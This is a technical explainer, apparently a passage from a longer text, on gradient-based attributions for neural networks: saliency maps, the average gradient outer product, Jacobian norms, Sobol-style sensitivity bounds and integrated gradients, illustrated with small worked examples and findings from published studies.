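Shah and colleagues applied the test to four datasets, comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to cause mistakes.

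| Dataset | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | positive | positive, and larger |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | no better than random | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | negative when keeping under 40% of pixels | positive |
| ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of photographs | negative when keeping under 40% of pixels | positive |

On the two sets of photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients were the more informative ones in ordinary networks. Training against stronger attacks increased the advantage of the large-gradient pixels on all four datasets. The test has a weakness, because a new network may use pixels that the original ignored or learn from the pattern of missing pixels.

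Shah and colleagues built images in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless pattern of lines. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the meaningless block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

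When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient for one image also marks places where useful information appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. The network has to recognise a digit in either block, so when the digit is at the bottom, making the upper block slightly more like a digit may still affect the score, although no training image contains two digits. The misleading part of the gradient can therefore come from a detector that the network learned and uses, responding to a combination that the data never contain, as well as from randomness left over from the start of training.

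### Training the same network again

If training leaves part of the gradient undetermined, two networks trained in the same way should have different gradients. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured this difference in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights, and all reached an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they divided the length of the average gradient map by the length of the standard deviation across networks. A ratio below 1 means that the part of the gradient that varies between networks is larger than the part they share. Across three network designs and two datasets, the ratio for plain gradients was between 0.44 and 0.59. Integrated gradients, with and without smoothing over added noise, had higher ratios in most cases but also stayed below 1.

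Starting weights explain only some of the variation. In a separate comparison, giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83. The remaining differences came from random choices during training, such as which images to process together. Woerl and colleagues did not separate the gradients into parts along and away from the data. Some of their networks seem to have relied on different real features of the same class, which would be a difference in learned behaviour.

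One recommendation is to average the maps over many networks. With 30 networks, the ratio improves by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. The average describes what training on these data tends to produce, so it is more useful to scientists studying the data than to someone checking one deployed network.

Changing the training examples has a similar effect. In *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, Choi and Farnia trained networks on separate portions of a dataset, ranging from a half to a sixteenth of the images. As the portions shrank, the networks' saliency maps for new images diverged faster than their predictions did. In another test, they designed small changes to an image that would disrupt one network's saliency map, then applied them to a second network. If the second network's gradients were unrelated to the first's, its map should change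 a lot. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the second network's maps before and after the change was 0.37 when each network was trained on half the data, and 0.28 when each was trained on a sixteenth. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the correlation fell from 0.12 to 0.03.

Choi and Farnia conclude that reliable gradient explanations require more training data than accurate predictions do, and their theoretical bounds on the error support this conclusion. The gradient maps of networks pretrained on a much larger dataset agreed almost perfectly with one another, though this may also be because the networks started from the same published weights. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is still uncertain whether the noise in such maps reflects features the network has learned or limitations of the method.

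### Real responses to unrealistic inputs

The off-data part of a gradient correctly predicts how the network would respond to a small unrealistic change, so it is not an error. The best evidence that such responses matter in practice comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that attackers alter slightly using gradients. An alteration too small for a person to notice is often enough to change the predicted class.

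Salvatore and colleagues explain this by measuring how much of the image space a network assigns to each class. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified them as, say, cats with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the images they found varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. The first figure partly reflects the starting points, since noise varies in every dimension. But it does mean that images the network confidently classifies as cats lie close to noise almost everywhere in the space. A photograph of a dog is therefore probably near one too.

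If this explanation is right, networks whose class regions have fewer dimensions should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this across 18 networks, but even the most robust ones had class regions with far more dimensions than real photographs have.

Two studies measured the off-data part of the gradient directly and found that robust training reduces it. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated 1,024-pixel images of handwritten digits from an autoencoder with ten adjustable numbers, so they knew the ten directions along the surface exactly. They divided the length of g_on by the length of the whole gradient. This ratio would be about 0.1 for a random direction. It averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one.

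The squared lengths of the gradient's two parts add up to the squared length of the whole, so squaring these figures gives each part's share. In the ordinary network, roughly 10% of the squared length lies along the surface and 90% away from it. But only ten directions lie along the surface, compared with 1,014 away from it, so the squared sensitivity per direction is about eleven times higher along the surface. The network did learn to respond more strongly to realistic changes, and off-data directions dominate its gradient because there are so many of them. In the robust network, about 46% of the squared length lies along the surface.

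High accuracy does not guarantee this alignment. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can classify all the data correctly even though its gradient is perpendicular to the surface for almost half the inputs. In their experiments, alignment rose quickly early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain why robustness and alignment occur together. Tiny random noise in off-data directions changes the output by an expected squared amount proportional to the squared length of g_off. A network is therefore relatively insensitive to small off-data noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the surface.

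This also explains why a general penalty on large gradients, which treats all directions alike, mainly reduces g_off. The network needs g_on to tell the classes apart, but shrinking g_off does not reduce accuracy on the data. Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity to off-data changes fell first, while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant and the gradients came to resemble those of a separate model trained to generate images. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, accuracy dropped sharply, and the gradients lost some of this resemblance.

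Later work supports this. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 study of explanations for large vision models, uses networks that limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Their gradients pointed towards the nearest real image of another class, and following them produced convincing pictures. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that more robust networks generally have more recognisable structure in the gradients that attackers use to reconstruct private training images. These networks also leak more about those images, so gradients that follow the data closely can be a privacy risk.

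A recognisable gradient is not necessarily a correct explanation. In a survey by Bordt and colleagues, people judged the part of an explanation that lies along the surface to be more structured than the rest in 580 of 600 comparisons. But a random direction along the surface also looks structured, and it contains no information about the network. Robust training yields clearer gradients, but it also produces a different network, so those gradients do not explain the ordinary network's decisions.

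## Averaging derivatives over the data

The gradient at a single example may depend on something peculiar to that example, such as a unit that happens to be saturated there. Averaging the gradient over every example in a dataset gives one number per input variable, but that number depends heavily on the method of averaging.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Let g(1), g(2), ..., g(N) be the derivatives of the output with respect to one input, computed at N data points. Three averages are common:

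signed mean = [g(1) + g(2) + ... + g(N)] / N

mean absolute value = [|g(1)| + |g(2)| + ... + |g(N)|] / N

mean square = [g(1)² + g(2)² + ... + g(N)²] / N

The signed mean is the average slope. It preserves the direction of the effect, but positive and negative slopes cancel. The Jacobian lens, a readout of language models' activations, uses an average of this kind. The mean absolute value and the mean square both avoid cancellation by dropping the sign, but the mean square gives more weight to large derivatives. The mean square alone cannot distinguish a steady effect from a rare, strong one. For example, if one input has a derivative of 1 at every data point, and another has a derivative of 10 at one point in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, both have a mean square of 1, but their mean absolute values are 1 and 0.1.

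Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues trace the mean squared derivative, in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (2014), to Zurada and colleagues, who used derivatives in 1994 to find inputs a network did not need. Kjems and colleagues then applied the idea to brain imaging. Their sensitivity map shows the mean squared derivative for each input, usually computed over a set of test examples.

In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) built the method into an R package. For each input, the package reports the derivative's signed mean, standard deviation and root mean square. The mean square equals the signed mean squared plus the variance, so together these numbers show whether the slope is constant or changes. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network on data from the formula Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise, with a third input that had no effect. All inputs had mean 0 and standard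 deviation 1. The true derivative for X1 is 2·X1, and the network's derivative had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2. For X2, the network's derivative was close to −0.5 everywhere. For the third input, it had a mean of −0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.03.

Pizarroso and colleagues interpret a large standard deviation of an input's derivative as evidence of a nonlinear effect. It can also indicate an interaction between inputs. If the output is x1·x2, for example, the derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which varies over the data even though the output is linear in x1 for any fixed x2.

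Their other example is a network that forecasts Madrid's daily electricity demand. Its derivative with respect to temperature is negative in winter, when people heat their homes, and positive in summer, when they cool them. Averaging over the year would mix these two effects, so the package can also plot the derivative over time.

### Averages in the three-input example

In the three-input example, f = x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) + 10·x2, the gradient is (1, 10, 0) for half the data and (0, 10, 0) for the other half. No derivative is negative, so the signed and absolute means are the same.

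| Input | Signed mean | Mean square | Variance of the input | Mean square times variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 10 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mean squared derivative for x2 is 200 times that for x1. Multiplying each by its input's variance reverses the ranking, and x1 then scores 50 times as high as x2. Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising the inputs before training, which also removes the dependence on units.

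The new ranking agrees with how much each input actually changes the output over the data. The part of f that involves x1 is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its variance is 0.25. The part that involves x2 has a variance of 0.01. The product in the table is exact for x2, whose effect is linear, but twice the correct value for x1. (Under certain conditions, a multiple of this product is an upper bound on an input's variance share.)

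Averaging also makes saturation less of a problem, since x1 now gets a positive score although its derivative is zero at x1 = 2. But this works only because the function still has a slope at x1 = 0. If we replace the part of f that involves x1 with

ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − 1.5)

the output at the data points stays the same, because this expression is also 0 at x1 = 0 and 1 at x1 = 2. Its derivative, however, is zero at both points, so all three averages for x1 are zero.

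Averaging gradients over the data does not remove their components in off-data directions either. Because x1 and x3 are equal throughout the data, adding c·(x3 − x1) to f leaves every output on the data unchanged, but the average gradient becomes (0.5 − c, 10, c). With c = 1,000, the mean squared derivative with respect to x3 is one million. When inputs always vary together, as x1 and x3 do, equally accurate networks can therefore have different derivatives, although Pizarroso and colleagues write that a sufficiently accurate network will have the same derivatives however it was trained.

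### When opposite effects cancel

When positive and negative effects are summed, they can cancel and completely hide a strong connection. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its boundary detectors are units that respond where a finely textured region meets a smooth one. They combine the activations of simpler units, some responding to texture on one side and some to texture on the other.

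Voss and colleagues measured how a boundary detector depends on units two layers back by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products, treating the nonlinear functions in between as linear. They call the results expanded weights. A unit two layers back that responds to fine texture excites the boundary detector through some paths and inhibits it through others. These effects cancel in the sum, so the boundary detector appears not to depend on the unit.

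A simple version has two inputs, the amount of fine texture on the left, l, and on the right, r:

b = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

If we remove the ReLUs, the two terms add up to zero. With them, the gradient with respect to (l, r) is (1, −1) when the left side has more texture and (−1, 1) when the right side does. If both cases are equally common, the signed mean is (0, 0), but the mean absolute value and the mean square are both (1, 1).

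Absolute and squared averages therefore show that the connection exists, but not that b compares the two sides. Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the gradient for one image, or finding the largest gradient that any image can produce. They also suggest factoring the gradients from many images, which means finding a few patterns that reproduce most of the gradients when combined. They don't demonstrate any of these remedies.

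### The average gradient outer product

A widely used way to find patterns shared by many gradients is to multiply each gradient by its own transpose before averaging:

G = (1/N) · [∇f(x(1))·∇f(x(1))ᵀ + ... + ∇f(x(N))·∇f(x(N))ᵀ]

Here x(1), ..., x(N) are the data points, and ∇f and ∇fᵀ are the gradient written as a column and as a row. Multiplying the column by the row gives a table whose entry in row i, column j is the derivative for input i times the derivative for input j. The average of these tables, G, is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Its diagonal contains the mean squared derivative for each input, as *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) points out. The other entries show whether the derivatives for two inputs tend to have the same sign or opposite signs.

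In the texture example, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give the table with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The negative entries indicate that l and r have opposite effects on b, which the mean squares could not show. We still cannot tell from G which side had more texture in any given case.

G also gives the network's sensitivity to a combination of inputs. If v is a unit vector, the mean squared rate of change along v is vᵀGv. This value is highest along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue, and the other eigenvectors are at right angles to it. Koyamada and colleagues call these directions principal sensitivity maps. They come from applying principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, to the gradients without first subtracting their mean.

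Koyamada and colleagues tested the method on a network that classified noisy images of ten fixed digit shapes. A map of mean squared derivatives showed which strokes affected the output most. The first, or main, direction also separated strokes whose presence indicated a digit from strokes whose absence did. When distinguishing a 9 from a 4, the network was more sensitive to the third direction than to the first. The third direction was strongest at the top stroke, which is enough to tell the two digits apart.

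The digits in this test were always in the same position, but handwritten digits vary in position and angle, so the same pixel can belong to different strokes in different images. Koyamada and colleagues warn that this makes the maps harder to interpret. Any average over a dataset has the same problem if the meaning of an input changes from one example to the next. It would be worse for text, where the fifth words of two sentences may have nothing in common.

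The main direction also depends on the units of the inputs. In the original three-input example, it is about (0.05, 1.00, 0), almost entirely x2. Dividing each input by its standard deviation first changes the direction to (0.99, 0.10, 0), almost entirely x1.

The main direction may also be one that the data never follow. With 1,000·(x3 − x1) added to the function, the main direction is about (−0.71, 0.01, 0.71), which means raising x3 while lowering x1. The data contain no such change. G still contains the sensitivity to realistic changes, but finding it requires knowing which direction to choose. In the direction (0.71, 0, 0.71), where x1 and x3 rise together, vᵀGv is 0.25 whatever the value of c.

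### The link to trained weights

If training builds the main directions of G into the weights, that would be evidence that these directions reflect what the network learned. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose that it does in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, with one row for each unit's incoming weights. The matrix WᵀW summarises how the layer uses its inputs, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one input. Their hypothesis, the neural feature ansatz, is that WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP with respect to the layer's inputs or, in some versions, to a power of it.

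They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was between 0.97 and 0.998. In the tabular experiments, they initialized the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted each layer's starting weights before computing WᵀW, so the comparison mostly measures what training added. *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, the version published in *Science* in 2024, extends the claim to language models and other kinds of network.

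Some of this agreement is unavoidable. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a layer's inputs is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the sums that the layer's units receive. If K is the average outer product of those second gradients, then

G = WᵀKW

If an input's weights are all zero, its entries in both matrices are therefore zero, whatever the network has learned. The agreement is exact if K is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the output is equally sensitive to every unit and different units' derivatives are uncorrelated. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) attribute the rest of the agreement to how gradient descent changes the weights, and prove that it arises in certain high-dimensional settings.

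Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the AGOP identifies inputs that a network relies on. They trained a network that recognised lipstick in photographs with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of the AGOP was unexpectedly large around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person reduced accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 points. This is better evidence than the correlations because it measures the effect of a large change to the input without using derivatives.

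The AGOP can also improve other kinds of model. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fit a kernel machine, which predicts from the similarity between examples. They then compute its AGOP, use it to reweight the inputs, and repeat. In a later comparison on 120 tabular datasets, *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 85.1% with this procedure and 83.7% without reweighting.

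### Where the link breaks down

The exact relationship depends on a network's depth. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that for L linear layers, WᵀW in the first layer equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. Suppose a network has one input and two layers that each multiply by 3. Its slope is 9, so its AGOP is 81. Since L is 2, we take the square root of 81, which is 9, the square of the first weight. The proof assumes that the layers' weights start out balanced in size. If they do not, the relationship still develops during training with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

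Nonlinear networks can break the rule even when they fit the data perfectly. Tansley and colleagues consider ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. Each unit uses one input, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. Both units are on at once for a quarter of the data, so the AGOP has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is still 0.89, so a high similarity does not mean that the rule holds exactly. Adding a third unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero would make the match perfect, although this unit has no effect on the output.

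More generally, different weights can compute the same function. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which rescaling the weights produces exact alignment without changing the function. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer that learn a linear function. With four or more hidden units, infinitely many arrangements of the units fit perfectly, and all have the same AGOP. For example, 2·x1 equals

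ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

All four units use x2, and WᵀW has the same diagonal entry for both inputs, but x2 cancels in the output, so its diagonal entry in the AGOP is zero. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that training from very small starting weights avoids such arrangements and brings every unit close to the direction of the learned function. The AGOP is the same either way because it depends only on the function and the data, so it cannot show how the hidden units compute that function.

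Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a dataset for which the AGOP and the trained weights differ almost completely. The correct output is 0.02·x1·x2 + x3·x4. All but one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), and in the rest each value is 0, 1 or 2 at random. At the common input the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), because x3 and x4 are both zero and changing either alone has no effect on the output. The AGOP therefore mostly reflects x1 and x2, while the trained weights are mostly used to compute x3·x4, whose coefficient is 50 times larger. The cosine similarity between the AGOP and WᵀW was below 0.068.

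The sensitivity described by the weights has a real effect on the output for this data. The common input always produces the same output, so all the variation comes from the rare inputs, and x3·x4 contributes thousands of times as much of it as the other term. The AGOP averages local derivatives taken only at real data points, yet here it highlights the input variables that explain almost none of this variation.

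As an alternative, Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive a formula from the condition that training has converged. At that point, the pull of weight decay on each weight balances the pull of the training error, which gives

WᵀW = −(1/(N·λ)) · [∇e(1)·h(1)ᵀ + ... + ∇e(N)·h(N)ᵀ]

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, h(i) is the layer's input for example i, and ∇e(i) is the gradient of that example's error with respect to h(i). The formula multiplies each gradient by the input, so it takes into account the values that actually occur. Its similarity to WᵀW was 0.994 in the constructed dataset, and it was also generally closer to WᵀW than the AGOP was in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, it requires weight decay and correlates poorly with the weights for most of training.

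The AGOP can also be misleading about which inputs matter in the world. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that in one high-dimensional setting, the directions that determine the correct output make up a vanishing share of a fitted model's AGOP, even if one averages over unlimited fresh data. Tansley and colleagues give a simpler example:

f = cos(n²·x1)/n + x2

For n = 10, the first term is a ripple that never exceeds 0.1 in size, so the function is almost the same as x2 alone. If both inputs are spread evenly between −π and π, the ripple's variance is 0.005, compared with 3.3 for x2. But the ripple is steep, so the mean squared derivative is about 50 for x1 and 1 for x2. Multiplying these by the input variances doesn't change their ratio, because both inputs have the same variance. Two networks can therefore make nearly identical predictions and still have very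 different averaged gradients, even when the inputs are independent.

### Jacobian norms and generalization

Researchers have also averaged the overall size of the Jacobian to compare whole networks. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) computed the norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and averaged it over test images.

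They first compared sensitivity near the training data and away from it. They trained a network on handwritten digits until it classified every training image correctly, then computed the norm along ellipses in the space of possible images. Some ellipses were random and stayed far from any real digit. Others passed through three training images, either of the same digit or of three different ones. The norm was roughly constant along the random ellipses, but along the others it dropped sharply near each training image. It was higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit.

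Part of this drop probably occurs because the network is confident about its training images, which saturates the probabilities. But Novak and colleagues also counted how often hidden units switched on or off along the ellipses, and found fewer switches near training images. This count does not depend on the final probabilities, so training had also made the function closer to linear around the data.

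They then compared thousands of fully connected networks with different sizes, depths and training procedures, including 2,160 that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. Networks with smaller average norms tended to have a smaller generalization gap, which is the difference between performance on training data and on new data. The same relationship held on three other image datasets. Training on random labels increased both the norm and the gap, while training on shifted copies of the images reduced both.

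The relationship was weaker for individual images. Most images with the largest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had far smaller norms than correctly classified ones did, presumably because the network was confidently wrong. Novak and colleagues studied only fully connected networks on image classification, and they caution against assuming the relationship holds for tasks such as weather forecasting, where a good model may need to be sensitive to small changes.

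Later studies examined how the relationship changes with network size and whether reducing the norm improves generalisation. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measures first and second derivatives near the data in networks of different sizes and at different stages of training. It follows up a conjecture that growing networks fit the training data by becoming less smooth, then become smoother again once they are large enough. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) tests the effect of penalising a large Jacobian during training. Stronger penalties generally lowered both the norm and the generalisation gap, which is better evidence than a correlation across networks.

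In some cases, however, the gap was large even though the norm was small. The paper suggests that this happened because the Jacobian at the data points no longer approximated the network's steepest slope. The function ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − 1.5) is an extreme example, because its derivative is zero at both data points although its output rises from 0 to 1 between them.

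## Measuring the effect of changes of realistic size

A network's output can change between data points even when its derivative is zero at every one of them. We can measure this change directly by moving an input from one value in the data to another and recording how much the output changes. Engineers routinely do this with simulations of rivers, structures and living cells, as part of global sensitivity analysis.

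### Dividing up the variance

The best-known global method comes from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, who published it in 1990. It divides the variance of the output among the inputs. For two inputs, one writes the function as

f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

Here f0 is the mean output. The term f1(x1) is the difference that knowing x1 makes to the mean output, and f2(x2) is the same for x2. Whatever remains is the interaction f12, which depends on the combination of the two values. If the inputs are independent, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output:

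V = V1 + V2 + V12

The first-order share of x1 is V1/V, the fraction of the variance that x1 explains by itself. Its total share, (V1 + V12)/V, also includes the interaction. With more than two inputs, the total share includes every interaction that involves x1. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) interprets the total share's numerator as the variance one would expect to remain after learning every input except x1.

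The method requires independent inputs, so we have to set x3 aside in the three-input example, f = x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) + 10·x2. The part of f that involves x1 has a variance of 0.25, and the part that involves x2 has a variance of 0.01. The two inputs don't interact, so these variances add up to an output variance of 0.26, of which x1 accounts for 96% and x2 for 4%. These shares don't depend on the units of the inputs, and saturation at x1 = 2 does not affect them.

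First-order and total shares can be very different. Suppose the output is x1·x2, and each input is −1 or 1 with equal chance. Knowing x1 alone does not change the expected output, which is 0 either way, so both first-order shares are 0. But once x2 is known, x1 determines the output, so both total shares are 1. Total shares can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts towards every input involved in it.

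### Estimating the shares by sampling

To estimate the shares, one draws two separate tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input. For each input i, one then makes a table Ci by copying A and replacing column i with the same column of B. Matching rows of A and Ci differ only in input i. After running the network on all the rows, one can estimate the total share as

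total share of input i ≈ (mean of [f(A) − f(Ci)]²) / (2·V)

The 2 is needed because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. In the example, redrawing x1 changes its value half the time, and each change moves the output by 1. The mean squared change is therefore 0.5, and dividing it by 2 × 0.26 gives 96% again. Matching rows of B and Ci share only input i, so the mean squared difference between their outputs, divided by 2·V, estimates the fraction of the variance that input i does not explain by itself. Subtracting this fraction from 1 gives the first-order share.

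Every step in this procedure moves an input between two values that occur in the data. Its disadvantage is that it needs N·(d + 2) runs for d inputs. With N = 1,000, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would require about 150 million runs, whereas averaging a gradient over 1,000 photographs takes 1,000 backward passes.

Morris proposed a method in 1991 that requires less computation. It changes one input at a time by a fixed and fairly large step, divides the change in output by the step, and averages the results over different starting points. In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) treat averaged derivatives as this method with very small steps.

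### How averaged derivatives limit the total share

When an input moves from one value to another, the output changes by the average slope along the way times the distance. So if the slope never exceeds M in size, the input's total share of the output variance V is at most M²·σ²/V, where σ² is the variance of the input. But the steepest slope of a neural network is hard to find and may be much steeper than a typical one.

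Sobol and Kucherenko proved in 2009 that, for some distributions, one can use the mean squared derivative instead:

total share of input i ≤ C · (mean squared derivative for input i) / V

The constant C depends only on the distribution of that input. For a normal distribution, it is the variance. For a uniform distribution, it is the squared width of the range divided by π², which is about 1.22 times the variance. No smaller constant works for every function. If the output is linear in a normally distributed input, the two sides are equal.

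Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol’ Sensitivity Indices*, also derive lower bounds. For a normal input with mean zero, the lower bound has the same form as the upper one, but with the squared signed mean in place of the mean square:

σ²·(signed mean)² / V ≤ total share ≤ σ²·(mean square) / V

The two bounds differ by σ²/V times the variance of the derivative. The standard deviation of the derivative, which the NeuralSens package reports, therefore also indicates how precisely averaged gradients determine the variance share. If the derivative is nearly constant, averaged gradients determine the share almost exactly.

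A function with a small, fast wobble, much like the ripple in the previous section, shows how loose the upper bound can be:

f = x1 + 0.1·sin(100·x2)

Let x1 and x2 be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The derivative with respect to x2 is 10·cos(100·x2), which ranges from −10 to 10.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean of the derivative | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared derivative | 1 | 50 |
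| Upper bound on the total share | 0.995 | 49.75 |
| Actual total share | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The bound is exact for x1. For x2, which contributes only 0.5% of the variance, the bound is 10,000 times too high and therefore uninformative, since no share can exceed 1.

Off-data directions are not involved here, since the inputs are independent and can take any value. The slope in x2 changes sign about every 0.03 units, so its effects cancel over longer distances. Two values of x2 typically differ by about 1, which changes the output by at most 0.2. The large derivative does matter if x2 comes from an imprecise sensor, since an error of 0.01 can change the output by almost 0.1.

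With a step of 1, Morris's method ranks the two inputs in this example correctly, giving x1 a score of exactly 1 and x2 a score of at most 0.2. It does so because its large steps miss effects on a much smaller scale than the step, which Kucherenko and Iooss consider a drawback of the method.

The derivative bound is most useful for ruling inputs out, because a small bound guarantees a small share. Kucherenko and Iooss show this with a standard test function, a product of eight factors that each depend on one input. For every input, the bound is about 4.9 times the total share. The bound for the most important input is 3.83, which is too far above the true share of 0.79 to be useful. But for each of the four least important inputs, the bound is 0.0005, low enough to ignore them. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives with at most four to six times the computation of one run. *Interpretable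 and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining simplified models of simulations, describes averaged derivatives as a scalable alternative to a full Sobol analysis if the function and the distribution satisfy certain conditions.

### When the data have a gap

One of those conditions fails in the last example of the previous section:

g = ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − 1.5)

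The function's gradient is zero at both data points, x1 = 0 and x1 = 2, yet x1 accounts for all of the variance in the output. The upper bound would require 1 to be at most C times 0, which is false for every finite C.

Suppose a small fraction p of the data is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, where g has a slope of 1. The mean squared derivative is then p, while the variance stays close to 0.25. The constant C must therefore be at least about 0.25/p, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. This lower bound is about 25 if 1% of the data lies in this region and 250,000 if one example in a million does.

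For any continuous distribution, Kucherenko and Iooss give a constant that is sufficient:

C = 4 · (largest value of min[F(x), 1 − F(x)] / p(x))²

Here F(x) is the fraction of the data below x, and p(x) is now the density of the data at x. In a gap in the data, the density is zero but half the data may lie on each side, so the ratio is infinite. An averaged gradient can therefore bound an input's effect only if the data include enough intermediate values for the average to reflect the slopes there.

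The bound based on the steepest slope still holds, but for g it is 1·1/0.25 = 4, which is uninformative. Finding the steepest slope also requires running the network on inputs that are not in the data. Gaps in the data are common, for example in answers to yes-or-no questions and in the token embeddings of language models. Even without a gap, a small sample can miss the steep parts of a function. In another test by Kucherenko and Iooss, estimates of the upper bound from fewer than 30 points sometimes fell below the true total share.

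### Summing derivatives along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, takes derivatives inside the gap. One chooses a reference input b, called the baseline, and draws a straight line from b to the input x that needs explaining. The attribution of input i is

(xi − bi) · (average of the derivative for input i along the line)

In practice, one averages the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line from the baseline to the input. For g, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 along the middle half of the line and 0 elsewhere. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, exactly the change in output.

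The attributions add up to the output at x minus the output at b, a property known as completeness. In the three-input example, with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and the input (2, 0.01, 2), the attribution of x1 is 2 × 0.5 = 1, because the output's slope with respect to x1 is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The attribution of x2 is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and that of x3 is 0. The total is 1.1, which equals the output at x because the output at the baseline is 0.

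Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the product x1·x2, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input 0.5. If x1 moves first and x2 second, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1, because changing x1 has no effect while x2 is still 0. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) considers alternatives to the straight line and notes that other paths also satisfy completeness but may not treat the inputs symmetrically.

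Sundararajan and colleagues argued from such requirements that the straight line was the only right choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply other sets of requirements that do single out the method. One set consists of completeness, linearity, a score of zero for any input that the function ignores, and a condition about symmetry.

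None of these requirements depends on how often inputs occur, so the method can still reflect theoretical sensitivity. If we again add c·(x3 − x1) to the three-input example, the attribution of x1 becomes 1 − 2c and that of x3 becomes 2c. With c = 1,000, these are −1,999 and 2,000, which still add up to 1. The attributions change even though x3 equals x1 at every point along the line, because each derivative measures the effect of changing only one of them.

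### Choosing where the path starts

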